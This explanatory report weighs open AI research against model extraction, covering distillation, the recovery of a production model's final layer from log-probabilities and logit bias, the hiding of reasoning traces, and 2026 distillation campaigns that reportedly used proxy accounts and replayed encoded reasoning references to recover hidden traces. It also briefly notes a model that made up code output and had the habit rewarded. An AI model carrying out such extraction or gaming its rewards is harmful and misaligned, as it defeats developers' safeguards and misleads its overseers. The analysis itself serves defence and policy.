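# Can AI research stay open while frontier models are defended against systematic extraction?

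## What do open research norms and extraction mean in AI?

Open research norms are AI researchers' customs of publishing their methods and results, sharing data and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and letting outsiders test and reproduce their claims. Extraction means obtaining a model's abilities, hidden reasoning or internal parameters by sending it questions, without access to the files that hold the model. The two conflict because if outsiders can study a model, rivals can learn from it too.

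### Models, weights and APIs

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers build one by training a neural network on a large amount of text, adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, until it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) well. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. From this training alone, it gained some ability to answer questions, summarise and translate. Developers now also use people's ratings of answers to steer a model's behaviour, and they train "reasoning models" to write out a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the step-by-step working that precedes an answer.

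A model's parameters are also called its weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through an API, the interface through which outside programs send prompts and receive outputs. An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download and run, within the terms of its licence. Open weights do not guarantee that the training data is well documented. *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, And other SoTA* (2025) notes that GPT-2's weights carry the permissive MIT licence while the documentation of its training data remains thin. Releasing weights is also irreversible. When OpenAI (2020) launched its first API, one of its reasons for not releasing the models was that it could cut off an abusive customer but could not recall a download.

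An API mostly returns text, but some also return log-probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each possible next token. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes a setting that returns the log-probability of every token in the answer, along with up to five of the most likely candidates at each position. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* gives an example in which a model labels a piece of text "Neutral" with a log-probability of −0.02, compared with −4.82 for "Positive" and −5.63 for "Negative". These correspond to probabilities of about 98%, 0.8% and 0.4%. Somebody who saw only the word "Neutral" would not know that the model assigned "Positive" about twice the probability of "Negative". Not every model offers these numbers. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user on OpenAI's forum quotes an error message saying that reasoning models do not support them.

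Customers get even less of the reasoning trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, says a customer can receive either a reasoning summary written by a second model or an empty field, the default on its recent models. No setting returns the raw trace. OpenAI likewise charges for reasoning tokens that its API does not show. A company cannot hide the trace of an open-weight model, because whoever runs the model can see everything it writes. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers what to do with the full trace of gpt-oss, the company's own open-weight model, and adds that its hosted models will not offer full traces for now.

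### Distillation, authorised and adversarial

Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose a teacher model answers 1,000 mathematics problems and shows its working. Somebody can then train a smaller model to reproduce those worked answers without access to the teacher's weights or training data. If the training goes well, the student also gets better at problems neither model has seen, because the worked answers include some of the method as well as the results.

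The name comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, though the idea is older: *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), a thesis on the subject, connects it to work on "model compression" from 2006. Hinton and his colleagues at Google noticed that a classifier's wrong answers are informative. An image model may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance it gives to a carrot, and the ratio reflects what the model has learned about how things resemble one another. To bring such ratios out, they flattened the teacher's probabilities before training the student on them. A network computes a raw score z for each option and turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

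q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the "temperature", is normally 1. Raising T spreads the probability around. Applied to the three labels in Google's example, a temperature of 5 turns 98%, 0.8% and 0.4% into roughly 59%, 22% and 19%, and now the student has something to learn from the runners-up.

On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When Hinton and colleagues also trained the smaller network to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the network that made 146 errors had none of the usual protections against overfitting. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers removed every 3 from the student network's training examples, and after they corrected a single setting, the student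 still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had presumably learned the shape of a 3 from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to other digits.

Developers distil their own models mostly to save money. Hinton's group wanted a speech recogniser as good as ten models voting together but as cheap to run as one, and their distilled model kept more than 80% of the gain in accuracy on individual slices of sound. Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, gives a more recent example, the fast and inexpensive Gemini Flash models that Google distils from its larger Gemini models. Toner, who heads a Georgetown University centre on technology and security and once sat on OpenAI's board, adds that with language models, distillation usually means prompting one model to write text that is then used to train another, which is simpler than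 the 2015 technique. She says this can speed up or replace certain stages of building a model but cannot be used to steal a whole model.

Adversarial distillation is systematic distillation of a model without its developer's permission. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, lists the usual signs: covert or indirect access, a breach of the terms of use, and a student model that acquires the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. The Forum acknowledges that people also use every method in the brief for benign purposes. Toner says that academics commonly distil commercial models in their research, and that most people regard this as legitimate so long as nobody is building a competing product. A developer may therefore see much the same queries in its logs from a graduate student and from a competitor. The definition also gives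 developers considerable discretion, because they write the terms that determine which uses are permitted. They still have reason to worry, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported campaigns against their models by Chinese firms in 2026.

Extraction covers distillation through an API, attempts to recover reasoning traces the developer has hidden, and attempts to work out some of the model's parameters from its answers.

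### What the norms ask for, and why

Under open research norms, researchers are expected to publish their methods and findings, share what they built (code, data, trained models, benchmarks), describe the work fully enough for others to repeat it, and let outsiders test the result. These norms are customs that a company can drop when it likes, but they were strong. Jeremy Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the AI community as "usually extremely open" about sharing trained models, which is why one company's refusal to share one drew such a strong reaction.

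Finding errors is the most familiar purpose. Before reporting GPT-4's scores on public benchmarks in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI checked whether any test questions had slipped into the model's training data, which would inflate its scores. It found that parts of BIG-bench, a large public benchmark, had been included by accident, and it left BIG-bench out of its results. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this, but it had not published the training data, so no outsider could have run the same check, and readers have to trust that the company caught everything.

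Openness also spreads benefits beyond the organisation that did the work. Google's researchers published the distillation method, for example, and according to Toner the major AI companies now use it routinely. Sharing models has the same effect. After OpenAI made versions of GPT-2 public, a developer named Adam King built a website where anybody could try them, according to the release timeline in a follow-up by OpenAI.

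Openness also lets outsiders check what companies say about their products. Some of what the public learned about GPT-2's dangers came from OpenAI's outside partners. Researchers at Cornell surveyed people on how credible they found its text, and a team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain it to produce propaganda for four different ideologies. Without such access, everyone depends on what the developer decides to report. Toner complains that companies decide whether, when and in what format to tell the US government how fast AI is advancing. She argues that test results, safety reasoning and the goals a company trains its models to pursue are of great public interest and would mostly be of little use to competitors. She considers training recipes, architectures and full datasets commercially sensitive and would not force companies to publish them. If she is right,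 developers could disclose much of what matters for public oversight with little commercial harm. This would be less useful to scientists who want to reproduce a result, because they need the training recipe.

### From GPT-2 to o1

The retreat from these norms can be dated fairly clearly to 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, dataset and training code because it feared that people would use the full model for misleading news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, admitted that the decision might be wrong, and quoted its charter, which had predicted that safety and security concerns would "reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

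Academic researchers in the field mostly disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model, Howard reported, and some suspected a bid for headlines. In reactions collected by Packt Hub, Anima Anandkumar accused the company of thwarting reproducibility, and Mark Riedl wrote that withholding the model inflated its importance and prevented replication. Others defended the decision. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, argued that AI research could only progress sustainably if researchers weighed a model's potential misuse before releasing it.

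In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, putting out increasingly large versions of GPT-2 at intervals so that people could study each one before the next arrived. A version with 345 million parameters came first, then one about half the size of the full model six months after the announcement, as MIT Technology Review reported. OpenAI released the full model's weights on 5 November 2019, within nine months of the announcement; The Next Web covered the release that day in *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That may mean that the fears were exaggerated, that the delay helped, or that GPT-2 wrote too unreliably to be much use to a criminal. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as such models improved.

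In June 2020 OpenAI offered its GPT-3 models through an API instead of releasing them, and gave three reasons. Selling access would pay for research, the models were too large for most people to run, and an API let the company respond to misuse. OpenAI also opened a programme for academics, which drew tens of thousands of applicants but initially admitted very few.

In March 2023 OpenAI withheld its methods too. The "GPT-4 Technical Report" gives detailed exam results but omits the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It said it would share more with third parties who could help it weigh those concerns against the scientific value of transparency. It still released Evals, its software for running benchmarks.

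With o1, in September 2024, OpenAI began to hide the model's raw chain of thought and show users a summary instead (*Learning to reason with LLMs*, 2024). The company hoped to monitor the raw text for problems such as attempts to manipulate the user. That would work only if the model could write freely, so OpenAI did not want to train the chain of thought to be presentable, and it did not want to show users the text without such training. It also listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons and acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages. Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took the phrase to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop other companies from training on its model's reasoning. As a developer who builds on these systems, he was unhappy about no longer being able to see how a model had handled his prompts. Landymore, in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban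 Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning*, draws on reporting by Ars Technica to describe how OpenAI enforced the rule, emailing users who asked about the model's reasoning to warn that they could lose access if they kept trying.

Anthropic soon moved the same way. Amazon Web Services' guide *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. There are exceptions to this trend, such as gpt-oss, whose reasoning is visible. But for their leading closed models, developers first withheld the weights, then the details of how the models were made, and then some of the output. They now openly cite the fear of helping competitors, which was absent from the 2019 announcement, alongside the fear of misuse.

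### The conflict

Outsiders can learn about a frontier model through APIs, papers and benchmarks, and each of these channels helps both scientists and people who want to copy the model. An academic testing a company's safety claims needs to ask the model many questions and keep the answers, which is also how a rival gathers training data. A paper detailed enough for readers to spot a mistake may also be detailed enough for a competitor to use. A public benchmark lets anyone compare models on equal terms, but it also gives copiers a set of good questions and a score to aim for. If developers restrict these channels, they may make it harder for others to reproduce expensive work for less money and keep powerful abilities from spreading without safeguards, but outsiders then have to take their word for what the models can do.

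## How can a model's abilities be copied through its API?

Someone who can only send prompts to a model can try to calculate its parameters from the numbers the API returns, or train another model to imitate it. The first method is exact but has recovered very little of any commercial model, and the best-known attempt obtained a single layer. The second method recovers no parameters, but the new model can pick up useful skills.

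### Recovering parameters from log-probabilities

A language model condenses each prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Its final layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of parameters, which gives a logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. The formula from Hinton's paper, with T set to 1, then turns the logits into probabilities. In symbols, the final layer computes

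z = W · g(p)

where p is the prompt, g(p) is a hidden state of h numbers, W is the matrix and z is the list of logits. That list is far longer than the hidden state. In Meta's LLaMA models, h is between 4,096 and 8,192, while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The 32,000 logits therefore cannot vary freely, because a few thousand numbers determine all of them.

Suppose that a model knows only four words and has a hidden state of two numbers, a and b. Its final layer scores "cat" as a, "dog" as b, "car" as a + b, and "bus" as 2a − b. Three prompts might give these results:

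| Prompt | Hidden state (a, b) | cat | dog | car | bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| C | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

An outsider sees only the four scores in each row. The scores for C equal the scores for A plus twice the scores for B, and any further prompt would also give some mixture of A and B. Since two rows are enough to build all the others, the outsider can work out, without seeing any of the model's parameters, that the hidden state must contain two numbers, which means the model's hidden dimension is two.

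In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed that this works on real systems. If Q is the matrix of logits collected from many prompts and H is the matrix of the corresponding hidden states, then Q = W · H. The rank of Q, which is the number of linearly independent outputs in it, can't exceed the hidden dimension h, and it reaches h once the prompts are numerous and varied enough. When they queried Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the rank stopped growing after about 2,048 outputs. Rounding errors make this limit less clear, so they looked for the point where the contribution of each extra dimension drops sharply. Their estimates were within one of the true figure for five of six open models. For the sixth, the smallest GPT-2, they measured 757 instead of the official 768, and then found that the model effectively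 uses only 757 of its dimensions.

Commercial APIs return log-probabilities instead of logits, but this hardly protects the model. A log-probability is the logit minus a quantity that is the same for every token after a given prompt:

log q_i = z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Subtracting one token's log-probability from another's cancels the shared quantity and leaves the difference between their logits. A bigger obstacle was that the APIs showed only the few most likely tokens. At the time, the APIs also had a "logit bias" setting that let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, and the researchers combined it with the log-probabilities to rebuild the whole list. They could also do this with logit bias alone, at about ten times the cost.

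With the full lists, they could also recover the final layer itself, apart from an unknown mixing of its hidden coordinates. With OpenAI's permission, they tried the method on five of its models:

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
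| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were right and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The researchers recovered the final layer only for ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues defended publishing by arguing that the weakness existed whether or not they reported it, and noted that another team had discovered it at about the same time.

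The hidden dimension is a trade secret because it roughly indicates a model's total size, but nobody can run a model from its last layer alone. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, that layer has 4,096 × 32,000, or about 131 million, parameters, roughly 2% of the total. In the 65-billion-parameter version, the share is about 0.4%. The researchers saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath, because the operations between them are not linear and the algebra used to recover the last layer no longer works. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, likewise considered full recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters. A company that wants a rival model's abilities therefore has to copy the model's behaviour rather than its parameters.

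### Copying behaviour by distillation

Zhao and colleagues describe the task formally. The copier sends N prompts, x_1 to x_N, and saves the teacher's responses, y_1 to y_N. The copier then looks for the student that makes the total

Σ_i L(student(x_i), y_i)

as small as possible, where L is a loss function, a number that grows as the student departs from what the teacher wrote.

Copiers are limited by their query budget, which is the number of calls they can make, and their data budget, which is the number of distinct useful prompts they have. Money can raise the query budget quickly, but repeating the same prompts adds little. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues trained small models on a teacher model's solutions to mathematics problems. When they collected three or eight solutions to each problem instead of one,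 the smallest model did slightly worse.

The choice of prompts depends on what the copier wants. A general assistant requires a broad range of prompts, while somebody who only wants a model that can find software bugs can concentrate on code. The teacher's response may be an answer or a piece of reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* points out that it may also be a judgment about which of several answers is better. In a Reuters interview quoted in Clubic's *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude*, a former Alibaba engineer explained that a team pays for the solution to a hard problem once and can then train on it repeatedly.

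Next the copier filters the responses. For mathematics or code, a program can discard wrong answers, but this helps less than one might expect. When Javaheri and colleagues let the teacher try each problem eight times and kept one correct solution, the students' accuracy rose by about one percentage point. Allowing 32 or 64 tries gave slightly worse results.

According to Clubic, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported in November 2024 that they had trained Qwen2.5-72B, a large model from Alibaba, on responses from OpenAI's o1. They selected about 5,000 responses, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and ended up with 10,750 examples in two languages. OpenAI was already hiding o1's raw reasoning by then.

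The student then goes through supervised training. It reads a prompt and the beginning of the teacher's response, and predicts the next token. For a response of T tokens, the loss is

L = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

where p is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote. If the student gave that token a probability of 0.1, the loss for it is 2.3; at 0.8, it falls to 0.22. Training adjusts the student's parameters to bring the total down over all the examples.

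None of this requires log-probabilities, though the 2015 method relied on the teacher's full set of probabilities. Javaheri and colleagues prove that training on sampled text pushes the student in the same direction on average, though with more noise. If a teacher writes "therefore" 70% of the time and "so" 30% of the time, those percentages can be estimated from a large enough sample of its writing. The proof assumes that the samples reflect the teacher's natural probabilities. It explains why withholding log-probabilities protects a model's final layer but does little to protect its behaviour.

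Finally, the copier can use reinforcement learning. The student attempts each problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. This step doesn't use the teacher, so it won't appear in the developer's logs.

Distillation still requires a decent model to start from. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) divides model training into pre-training, which teaches language and general knowledge; mid-training, which adds specialised knowledge; and post-training, which brings out behaviour such as following instructions or reasoning through a problem. Distillation of the kind described here mostly supplies post-training data. The copier has to carry out the earlier stages or download an open-weight model, and needs computing power for the training. The Frontier Model Forum says that a student's abilities depend partly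 on how many outputs the copier can get and how much computing power is available to train on them.

### Why a reasoning trace teaches more than an answer

Suppose a student model is trained on a teacher model's reply to "What is 17 × 24?" If the reply is just "408", the student can memorise it, but that doesn't help with 18 × 23. If the reply shows that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and 340 plus 68 is 408, each step is easy enough for a weak model to learn, and the same steps work for other numbers. A worked solution also provides more feedback than a bare answer, because it contains many more tokens and the loss has a term for each one. Reinforcement learning provides much less information per attempt, because the only feedback is whether the attempt was right.

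A trace can also record a mistake and how the teacher recovered from it, which a polished answer leaves out. *The Trace Is the Teacher* (TheSequence, 2026) describes how DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the reasoning model R1, used such traces in January 2025. The company had R1 write about 800,000 worked solutions, including false starts and self-corrections, and filtered them for correctness and readability. It then trained six smaller open models, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, on these solutions without any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek was free to distill its own model, but the same method works on traces from someone else's.

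Longer reasoning from a stronger teacher can lower a student's scores. Javaheri and colleagues tried several teachers on a 7-billion-parameter student, which averaged 70.0% on three mathematics tests before training. It reached 80.1% with their usual 14-billion-parameter teacher and 80.4% with a teacher its own size, but fell to 54.4% with Qwen3-14B, a newer reasoning model. The most likely explanation is that the researchers cut off answers at 2,048 tokens, and a student that has learned to reason at great length may run out of room before it reaches a conclusion. They also cite other work which finds that students struggle to learn from much more capable teachers, and this may also have contributed.

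### How much students gain

Early evidence was reassuring for developers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's outputs. Human raters found the models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's. More targeted tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples did not cover well. The models had picked up ChatGPT's style more than its ability, and the raters had mostly noticed the style.

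Two years later, in *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on only 1,000 carefully chosen questions, with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. The student outscored OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. The two findings can be reconciled because Gudibande's group tested whether imitation improves a model in general, whereas the *s1* team trained on reasoning traces for one kind of problem, tested the student on that kind, and began with a much stronger model.

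The strength of the starting model seems to matter a lot. Javaheri and colleagues tried the thousand s1 questions with their own teacher. Their 7-billion-parameter student averaged 79.6%, close to the 80.1% it reached with their usual, much larger set. A student with half a billion parameters scored 35.0% on a test of school-level word problems, compared with 45.1% after training on the usual set and 35.6% without any such training. A thousand good examples were apparently enough to bring out what the larger model could nearly do already, but they did not improve the smaller one's score.

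Researchers disagree about whether distillation or reinforcement learning improves reasoning more, and the main experiment in Javaheri and colleagues was meant to clear this up. They took eight base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and trained them on the same problems by each method. The teacher was nearly always a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. They then tested the students on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on two harder sets, Minerva Math and MATH500. They had enough computing power to try distillation followed by reinforcement learning on five of the models. The average scores were:

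| Base model | Before training | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |

The combination came out ahead for all five models. Adding distillation to reinforcement learning raised scores by six or seven points for Llama and Gemma, but by only 0.5 to 1.3 points for the three Qwen models, which could easily be noise. On the 500 questions in MATH500, the 1.5-billion-parameter model got just three more right. When the researchers trained the smallest Qwen model again as a control for another experiment, the combination scored 40.6%, only 0.3 points above reinforcement learning alone. A second run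 with Llama, using a different teacher and harder problems, still showed a gain of 3.6 points. The evidence for combining the methods therefore comes mostly from the models that were bad at mathematics to begin with.

Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation for seven of the eight models, sometimes by a wide margin. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, reached 64.7% with reinforcement learning and 36.6% with distillation. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 84.7% after distillation and 79.3% after reinforcement learning. This model often answered questions by writing Python code and then making up the code's output. Its answers were often right anyway, so reinforcement learning rewarded the habit. The teacher's solutions contained no code, and training on them removed the habit. Distillation can teach a student a better method that it doesn't already use, which reinforcement learning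 can't do because it selects among the student's existing behaviors.

The researchers' pass@k results help explain why the order matters. Pass@k is the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on a single try has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 independent tries. Reinforcement learning can then improve the model by rewarding the successful attempts. If the chance is zero, there is nothing to reward and the model never improves on that problem.

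Javaheri and colleagues drew 256 answers to each question from each model and measured pass@k for k up to 128. Reinforcement learning improved pass@1 more than distillation did, while distillation improved pass@k more when k was high. Distillation enabled models to solve more problems occasionally, and reinforcement learning then made them solve those problems regularly. Combining the two gave the best accuracy and, in some cases, a higher pass@k as well.

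They trace the difference to the loss functions, though they call this part of their explanation speculative. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions and the teacher uses each half the time. A student that gives the second solution a probability of only 1% has a loss of 4.6 whenever the teacher uses it, compared with 0.7 if it had split its probability evenly. Distillation therefore pushes the student to cover everything the teacher does, even if that puts some probability on wrong answers in between. Under reinforcement learning, a student that always uses the first solution gets full reward, so training does little to preserve the second.

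A student model's score straight after distillation may therefore understate how capable the copier's final model will be. Javaheri and colleagues argue that tests of defences have been flawed because they stop at that point.

These experiments can't show how well this works at the frontier. The five students that received both kinds of training had at most 3 billion parameters, and their main teacher had 14 billion. The finding that reinforcement learning beats distillation is also less secure with larger models. At 32 billion parameters, one model trained with reinforcement learning scored 93.6%, a distilled model scored 91.4%, and another model trained with reinforcement learning scored 85.1%, so the details of the training mattered more than the choice of method. The tests were also all mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Finding a flaw in a large piece of software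 takes many steps, and someone copying that ability might need far more examples to teach it to a student.

A well-funded rival would also start from a much better model than these. That model might gain as little from a teacher as the Qwen students did, or it might have reached problems where only a better model's solutions will help. Experiments on small models can't show which is true, how many responses a rival would need, or how close the copy would come to the original. Javaheri and colleagues reply that large developers already train this way, and point out that DeepSeek went through three rounds of distillation followed by reinforcement learning. That is good evidence that the sequence works at scale, but DeepSeek's own model generated the improved data between rounds, so the example doesn't show how much a competitor's outputs would add.

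### Cyber ability and exact reasoning traces

OpenAI can run experiments closer to the frontier, and on 20 November 2026 it described one that tested whether a model that learns from harmless work, such as coding and defensive security, also gets better at attacking computer systems, and whether access to the teacher's exact reasoning increases that gain. Every training run started from the same pretrained student. Some students learned from the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool use that a customer would normally see. Others learned from the teacher's exact reasoning traces.

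After supervised training, the students with exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests. Accounts differ on what happened after further reinforcement learning. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026), a post on a software developer's blog, gives the impression that the students with exact traces did better again. *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, a news agency report from Asianet Newsable, says the advantage persisted "at higher inference budgets", meaning when the student could use more computation to produce its answers. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* gives the fullest account. It says that the students with exact traces stayed ahead only at the largest budget OpenAI tested, and that the students that had seen only summaries did better with less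 computation.

OKDIARIO's version is probably the most reliable, because it is the most specific and is consistent with the agency's report, which leaves out the smaller budgets. O'Shei's version leaves out the condition altogether. If OKDIARIO is right, the value of exact traces after reinforcement learning depends on how long the student is allowed to think. That would make sense if exact traces teach a student to reason at length, which helps only when the budget is large enough for it to finish. Neither news report gives the scores or the budget sizes, so readers can't tell from them how large the lead was at the top budget or how large the deficit was at smaller ones.

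OKDIARIO reports that OpenAI nevertheless took the results to suggest that protecting its models' reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack abilities. This inference has some merit, since a serious attacker would presumably pay for the largest budget. But OpenAI has a commercial interest in hiding the traces, and the comparison measures only what exact traces add to the material customers can already see, not how much cyber ability students get from that material alone. OpenAI itself warns that a model trained on many benign outputs may learn skills that also help an attacker. In mathematics, at least, Javaheri's group found that students trained on reasoning rebuilt from visible summaries roughly matched those trained on full traces once both had been through reinforcement learning.

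## How much extraction has been observed, and how much did it matter?

Between February and September 2026, AI developers reported more than 200 million exchanges with their models that they blame on unauthorised distillation or related abuse by Chinese firms. Anthropic reported nearly all of these exchanges, and nearly three-quarters of the total concern one accused firm, Alibaba. There is little doubt that extraction happened on a large scale, but nobody has published the evidence that would settle how much it improved the rivals' models.

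### The disclosed campaigns

The year's first disclosures came in February. Google reported that a single campaign had sent its Gemini models over 100,000 requests, and it blamed companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI wrote to the US House committee on competition with China. Its main charge, according to Just Security, was that DeepSeek employees had bypassed OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically harvesting its models' outputs.

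On 23 February, Anthropic gave much larger figures in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It had counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to three Chinese developers: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models (over 3.4 million), and DeepSeek (over 150,000). MiniMax and Moonshot mostly wanted Claude's skill at coding and using software tools. DeepSeek's campaign was more varied. It had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, and write out the reasoning behind answers that were already complete. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

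The US government took up the accusation in April. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote in a memo quoted by ASIS International that the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reported that Anthropic accused Alibaba in late June of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to MeriTalk, the agencies believe these firms have taken billions of tokens from US models, over millions of interactions, since at least late 2024.

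Anthropic's second account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), followed in September and covers seven Chinese developers. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day. Alibaba's operators made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer by adding a fixed instruction to every request. Anthropic says the operators saved this reasoning and used it to train Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models.

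Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges in the same three months to Moonshot, and over 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek. It alleges that both companies secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off Claude's replies as the work of their own models, while collecting exchanges for training. Anthropic also says both recovered reasoning it had hidden. Claude's API returns a coded reference to the raw reasoning, and the customer sends that reference back in later requests. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions, and got Claude to turn them back into text.

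The remaining cases are smaller or harder to count. Anthropic attributes over 3.4 million exchanges in 17 days to Zhipu (Z.ai) and over 400,000 in 20 days to Xiaomi, which replayed its own users' coding sessions through Claude. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries that logged people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax allegedly used a shell company to set up a reseller of US models, and Anthropic infers that the purpose was to collect the conversations. Purchased transcripts don't appear in a developer's logs as the buyer's queries, so the published totals leave out some of the data that rivals obtained.

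*Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published on 30 September, reports far smaller numbers. The activity began in the first week of July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when over 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that followed one extraction pattern, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI* reports that OpenAI later found similar prompts from more than 15,000 users. OpenAI had shut the activity down by 28 July, and it described the requests as attempts that had not necessarily succeeded.

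More claims have appeared since, with much weaker support. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* repeats a report by The Information that both firms relied heavily on OpenAI's flagship model to train their newest ones. That report is based on unnamed sources, and neither OpenAI nor the two accused firms had confirmed it.

These totals count exchanges, not training examples. Some of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges were customers' requests that it relayed to get answers, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of what it relayed. Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up data it had already extracted. Alibaba also used Claude as an engineering assistant, to build infrastructure and study model architectures. Anthropic's count for DeepSeek has risen from 150,000 to 12.1 million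 since February, which could mean that DeepSeek extracted far more, that Anthropic got better at detecting it, or both.

### Why the traffic looks ordinary

Dividing the exchanges by the accounts gives a better idea of what a provider is up against.

| Accused | Reported by | Period | Exchanges or requests | Accounts or users | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Anthropic, February | not stated | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 |
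| Alibaba | Anthropic, September | peak day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 |
| Zhipu | Anthropic, September | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | about 2,800 |
| Xiaomi | Anthropic, September | 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 270 |
| Moonshot (relayed requests) | Anthropic, September | 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56 |
| Moonshot-linked users and others | OpenAI, via Tom's Hardware | 2 days | 16,000 | over 4,000 | 4 |

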